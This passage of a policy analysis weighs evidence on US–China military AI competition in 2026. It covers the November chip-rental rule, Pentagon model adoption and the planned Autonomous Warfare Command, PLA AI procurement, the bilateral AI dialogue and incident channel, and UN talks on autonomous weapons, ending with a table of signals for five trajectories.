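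A signpost for a one-sided lead is harder to interpret. METR found that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, which suggests that AI is speeding up American research. But Chinese laboratories may be speeding up too, and without a similar estimate for one of them, the finding fits a two-sided race about as well as a one-sided lead.

### The November chip rule

On 16 November the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centers, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Until then, a Chinese laboratory could use Nvidia's best chips in another country without importing any. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (2026) explains that advanced chips in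 data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies now need a license. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen.

The most specific claim about its effect concerns Moonshot, a Chinese AI laboratory. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites unnamed sources who say that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses overseas access entirely. At METR's pace, time horizons grow about threefold in six months and tenfold in a year, so each new Moonshot model would have a much larger gap to close.

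This is a forecast, and the rule requires licenses instead of banning all access. A company that wants help from Beijing also has a reason to exaggerate its difficulties. Late releases from several Chinese laboratories during 2027 would be better evidence, especially if their American rivals kept to their usual schedules.

Smuggling could weaken the rule. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate hearing on 3 December that he now believes people are smuggling computers containing the company's chips (PBS News, 2026, *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*).

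Chinese customers have also ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, which they can legally import, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November. The H200 is a second-tier chip, but he said it was still the most advanced one that China could buy with a license. He thinks China is trying to build its own chips and is "probably many years behind". The low orders could mean that Chinese companies were renting enough computing power abroad, or that Beijing wants them to use Chinese chips even if this slows them down. If H200 orders rise once the new rule makes overseas rental difficult, the companies were probably using rented chips instead of buying H200s.

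The rule favors a one-sided lead only if it slows Chinese laboratories more than it pushes China to build a chip industry that Washington can't control. It also strains relations between the two governments. Analysts cited in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) list the new chip curbs among the tests of the US–China truce, along with an unfinished tariff deal and political changes in Washington.

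Chip controls cannot recall models that developers have already published. In August the Trump administration told the largest AI companies that it would review new models to make sure they couldn't help people make biological weapons or break into the networks that control nuclear weapons. The reviews exempt open models, including many Chinese ones. An executive at a company that officials had briefed on the policy objected that open models can be just as dangerous. Open models favor an adoption contest because both militaries can use them, but they also favor breakdown because criminals can use them too. While arguing that American laboratories must keep their lead, Bessent said that attackers are already using "dangerous" Chinese models, but the reported remarks don't include examples.

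### How fast American forces get new models

A Pentagon official said in August that the department had recently integrated a version of Google's Gemini within four days of its commercial release. Pete Hegseth's target is 30 days. If four-day integration became normal, a six-month American lead in models would start to matter to the armed forces. Paul Scharre argues that slow adoption wastes such a lead.

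The four days measure only how long it took to get access to a model, and routine use could still be years away. A headquarters that wants to plan an air campaign with Gemini also has to connect it to classified data, test its advice, train its officers and decide who is responsible for mistakes. The official spoke anonymously, at a time when the Pentagon was rejecting complaints that it was slow.

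The dispute with Anthropic shows how access can be lost for political reasons, although the Air Force soon suspended its order to remove the company's products from weapons software. The National Security Agency kept using Anthropic's Mythos model throughout the dispute, and one recently departed senior official said giving it up would have been "unilateral disarmament".

That remark suggests that the dispute shows more than friction. The government tried to punish a supplier and partly backed down, apparently because the supplier's model was too useful, which is how a government might behave in a race. If the friction persists despite the model's usefulness, for instance if the contractors still have to remove the products, that would be stronger evidence for an adoption contest in which institutions matter more than models.

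The budget is similarly ambiguous, because much of the $102.5 billion requested for AI and autonomous systems depends on a special bill that senators already doubted in June. Republicans then suffered losses in the November midterm elections, which *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) mentions among Trump's political problems. The new Congress in January is probably less likely to pass such a bill. A failed request would still be evidence of what the administration wants, but not of an arms race by Michael Wallace's measure, which counts spending.

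### The planned Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September Hegseth announced a new command that would combine the military's scattered drone programs under one four-star officer. The office setting it up is called Project Agincourt, after the 1415 battle in which English archers with longbows defeated a larger French army. Its leaders sent senior officials a one-page memo on 30 November, which Vincent (2026) describes in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. It sets these dates:

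| Date | Step |
| --- | --- |
| 4 December 2026 | Send instructions to the armed forces and direct the services on career fields for robotics |
| 31 December 2026 | Discuss the command's powers with Congress |
| 7 January 2027 | Nominate the first permanent commander |
| 1 October 2027 | Reach initial operational capability |

Initial operational capability means an organization can begin to do its job, usually with only some of its people and equipment. The Pentagon wants the command to have "service-like authorities", which would let it do some of what the Army or Navy does, such as buying equipment. US Special Operations Command already has such powers. Creating a new command at this level requires a law. Under the memo, Hegseth can delegate powers he already has if Congress doesn't act, but a later secretary could take them back.

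The services are also reorganizing. *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reports that each will have its own part of the command. The Army is also setting up a Futures and Autonomous Systems Command, which its leaders ordered on 1 October (Scanlon, 2026, *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare*). These organizations could speed up adoption, or they could spend their first years in disputes over who controls which drones.

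The new command's mission includes "winning the cost exchange". If a $20,000 drone forces an enemy to fire a $1 million missile (invented prices), the side with the drones gains even if it loses every drone. This fits the Army War College study's prediction that two militaries with similar AI will fight wars of attrition, and it makes production rates worth watching. To win the cost exchange over Taiwan, the United States would need enough cheap drones with enough range to be useful across a wide ocean.

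The announcement is a weak signpost. *Vision For New Autonomous Warfare Command Laid Out By Pentagon* (Trevithick, 2026) describes the command's focus as advancing autonomous and robotic capabilities that forces can use in operations. The United States would want those capabilities in a race, in an adoption contest and even under managed rivalry. Missed dates would be more informative. If Congress refused the powers and the October 2027 date slipped by a year, that would support Scharre's view that institutions are slow.

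American rules on autonomous weapons also affect how fast the command can move. Qi cites the Pentagon's policy on them, Directive 3000.09, as an example of restraint. The directive requires designs that let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and senior officials must review certain weapons before formal development and again before fielding. But the directive is internal policy, and the board created by Hegseth's January memo can waive it, so in principle the administration could remove this limit without asking Congress.

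### What outsiders can see of Chinese adoption

The Pentagon's latest report on China's military, from December 2025, described progress toward the PLA's 2027 goal. This progress is evidence that China is preparing for a possible war over Taiwan, but it is weak evidence about the use of AI because it covers the whole force, and ships or missiles could account for most of it.

*Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, CSET, 2025) covers more than 2,800 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024. State-owned arms makers won many of the contracts, but so did universities and younger private companies. The PLA is therefore drawing on civilian AI, much as Hegseth wants the Pentagon to do.

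A contract award shows only that the PLA has chosen a supplier. The supplier may deliver late or deliver something that soldiers don't use. Even a good system becomes a military capability only when units have trained with it and can repair it. Award notices can also understate what the PLA is buying, because it keeps its most sensitive contracts secret. These awards are also at least two years old and predate most of the models discussed here.

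Parades have a similar weakness. On 3 September 2025 the PLA showed unmanned aircraft, ground vehicles and very large underwater drones in Beijing, many of them carried on trucks. Spectators could judge their size and shape, but not how many the PLA owns or whether a drone can find a target when an enemy jams its communications. Displays are also easy to stage for foreign analysts. They show the capabilities Beijing wants others to believe it has, which are often close to the ones it wants to acquire.

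Chinese military writers are less confident in the PLA's AI than its parades suggest. For *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, Bresnick (2024) reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles, most of them by defense experts. The experts worried about poor data, weak networks, vulnerability to cyberattack and systems that commanders can't trust. Data is poor partly because China last fought a major war in 1979. These complaints deserve some weight because they embarrass the PLA. But the experts may also have been seeking money to fix the problems they described, and the articles predate ChatGPT, so better models may have solved some of those problems.

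Together, these sources show that the PLA wants AI, pays for it and has worried about making it work. They don't show which systems are in routine use. Reports that ordinary units had used an AI planning tool in an exercise, made mistakes with it and done better the next year would be much stronger evidence, but the PLA would have little reason to publish them.

Secrecy also distorts the comparison with the United States. The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic became public because Americans talked to reporters. A similar quarrel between the PLA and a Chinese company would probably stay hidden, so the lack of visible friction in China is almost no evidence that adoption is smoother there.

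Chinese spending gives no clear sign of a race. China's official defense budget has recently grown by about 7 percent a year, below the 10 percent that Wallace associated with arms races. But the official figure leaves out some military spending and doesn't show how much goes to AI.

### The dialogue and the incident channel

The November 2024 statement by Xi and Joe Biden on human control covers only "the decision to use nuclear weapons". It leaves each country free to use AI in the warning systems and analysis that leaders would rely on to make that decision.

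Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. Ng lists better communication on AI risks among the results of the first two meetings, but the concrete steps came in September. Shortly before Xi's visit to Washington, Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) reports that American officials proposed a dialogue in which the two countries would notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. On 24 September China's Commerce Ministry announced that the two sides had held their first dialogue on AI, as part of their trade negotiations.

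During the visit, the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue and to create a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) gives the American version. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes it beside the Chinese State Council's text, and Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reports the same two steps. The American text calls AI "super intelligence", or SI, the Trump administration's term for AI in general, not only for systems far beyond human ability.

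After the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November, Bessent told the television channel CNBC that the two presidents had also agreed on human involvement in military decisions. The Chinese state news agency's account, republished by Xiong (2026) as *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, is more general:

| | American version | Chinese version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name of the talks (September) | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
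| Next exchange (September) | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| New channel (September) | for "SI incidents" | for "AI incidents" |
| Human control (November) | people always take part in military decisions that use AI, and no major operation starts without one | AI always remains under human control; no mention of military decisions |
| Other remarks on AI (November) | American laboratories must keep their lead | Xi wants coordination on security risks; Trump wants cooperation on super intelligence |

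The September texts match closely, apart from the name and one word about timing, but Bessent's November account includes a military commitment that does not appear in the Chinese one. Beijing may accept the commitment but prefer not to publish it, or Bessent may have turned a general remark about human control into a more specific promise. On 28 November, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

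Even Bessent's version would allow an officer to approve a drone attack near Taiwan and let the drones choose every target, because a person would still have been involved in launching the operation. The word "major" also leaves out small clashes, which might start a war that nobody intended. A text that defined these terms would be a much better signpost than an interview.

### Did the November exchange take place?

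As of 5 December, neither government appears to have announced that the exchange due by November had taken place. On 8 October a reporter asked Mao Ning, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokeswoman, when the first meeting would be and whether senior officials would attend. She told the reporter to ask the responsible department. On 10 November Bessent said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still described the talks as due.

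Officials may have met privately, and the governments could count the summit as the exchange, although two presidents talking for an hour is very different from experts comparing how they test models. An analyst who had written in October that "the dialogue will meet by the end of November" would have to decide what counts as a meeting. On a strict reading, the deadline seems to have passed without one, which is modest evidence against managed rivalry.

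The incident channel is also hard to assess. EconoTimes found no public details about who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. So far there is public evidence only of an agreement to create the channel, which is a weaker sign of managed rivalry than a working channel would be.

Qi suggests what a useful channel might do. Officials would not try to settle blame or solve the whole crisis. They would try to find out whether a dangerous anomaly is real, whether it is spreading, and whether someone has faked it. Each side would quickly send a few facts:

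- when the incident happened
- which sector it affected
- how confident the sender is about who caused it
- any signs of deception
- what the sender has done to contain it

A format like this could help with the problem in the Thailand exercise, where it was hard to believe a government that blamed an algorithm for an attack. But an attacker could use the same five facts to judge how well an attack had worked, so both sides would have reasons to share less than they know.

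The AI dialogue began in trade negotiations, and its main American spokesman is a treasury secretary. The officials involved would be well placed to discuss a model that escapes from a company's servers, but not a drone that fires on a ship. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the governments also agreed in September to speed up work on military crisis communications. Progress on those communications might matter more than the AI channel in a war over Taiwan. The tie to trade is also a risk, because the tariff truce expires on 10 January 2027 and a new trade fight could interrupt the AI talks.

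Lonergan regards the dialogue and the channel as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that help rivals understand each other and avoid accidental escalation. They have no means of enforcement or verification, and they don't change the balance of AI power or slow either country. By that standard, the agreement would fail if a real incident happened and nobody used the channel, but not simply because both governments keep racing.

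The two governments may also disagree about what counts as an incident. Lonergan notes that Chinese leaders see AI as a possible danger to the Communist Party's rule as well as to international security. If a model helped Chinese citizens avoid censorship, Beijing might consider it a security incident while Washington considered it normal use.

Their motives also differ. Evan Medeiros, a former National Security Council official, told reporters in August that China seemed more interested in discussing AI than nuclear arms control or missile defense, because its leaders recognize that the United States leads in capability. The side that is behind has good reason to propose limits, so China's interest is only weak evidence that it would keep them after catching up. Trump has less to gain from limits while the United States is ahead. In September he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because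 he wanted to preserve American leadership, and in Shenzhen he opposed global rules that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

The next test is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where AsiaOne reports that Trump and Xi plan to meet again. A joint text on military decisions, or the names of the officials who will answer the incident channel, would be stronger evidence for managed rivalry than another friendly meeting.

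### The UN decision on autonomous weapons

On 21 November, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons, after 13 years of discussion. Experts have two years to write a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding (The Science Diplomat, 2026, *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*). The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

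The experts' deadline is about a year after the Pentagon wants its Autonomous Warfare Command to start operating. Both the United States and China could therefore field many more autonomous weapons before there is a text to sign. Qi says Beijing has called for UN rules on military AI, but a government gives up little by supporting negotiations that will end after the weapons it is building are in service. The decision is slight evidence for managed rivalry. It would be stronger evidence if the two governments backed the same definition of an autonomous weapon.

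### Signals for and against each trajectory

An asterisk marks a signal that fits more than one trajectory. A signal can also appear in both columns of the table, because it may favor one trajectory and count against another.

| Trajectory | Signals for | Signals against |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One-sided lead | China is years behind in chipmaking; AI is speeding up research at Anthropic*; the chip rule may slow Chinese laboratories* | The gap between the best models is only about six months; people are smuggling Nvidia chips |
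| Two-sided race | The gap between models is small*; the Pentagon has requested far more money for AI; Trump opposes global AI rules*; the chip rule adds to mistrust* | China's official defense budget is growing at its usual rate; the CNAS study doubts that AGI is Beijing's main goal |
| Adoption contest | The gap between models is small*; open models are available to both militaries*; the Anthropic dispute disrupted contractors' plans; both militaries buy civilian AI* | A lead of six months is worth more as AI progress speeds up; the chip rule may make copying slower |
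| Managed rivalry | The presidents met three times in 2026; they agreed on a dialogue and an incident channel; the 2024 nuclear statement; the UN will draft rules | Neither government has announced the exchange due by November; the accounts of the Shenzhen meeting differ; nobody can verify or enforce the promises |
| Breakdown | Government reviews exempt open models*; Bessent says attackers use Chinese models; the chip rule could make Beijing feel trapped* | Both governments want better military crisis communications; relations were friendly enough for another summit in December |
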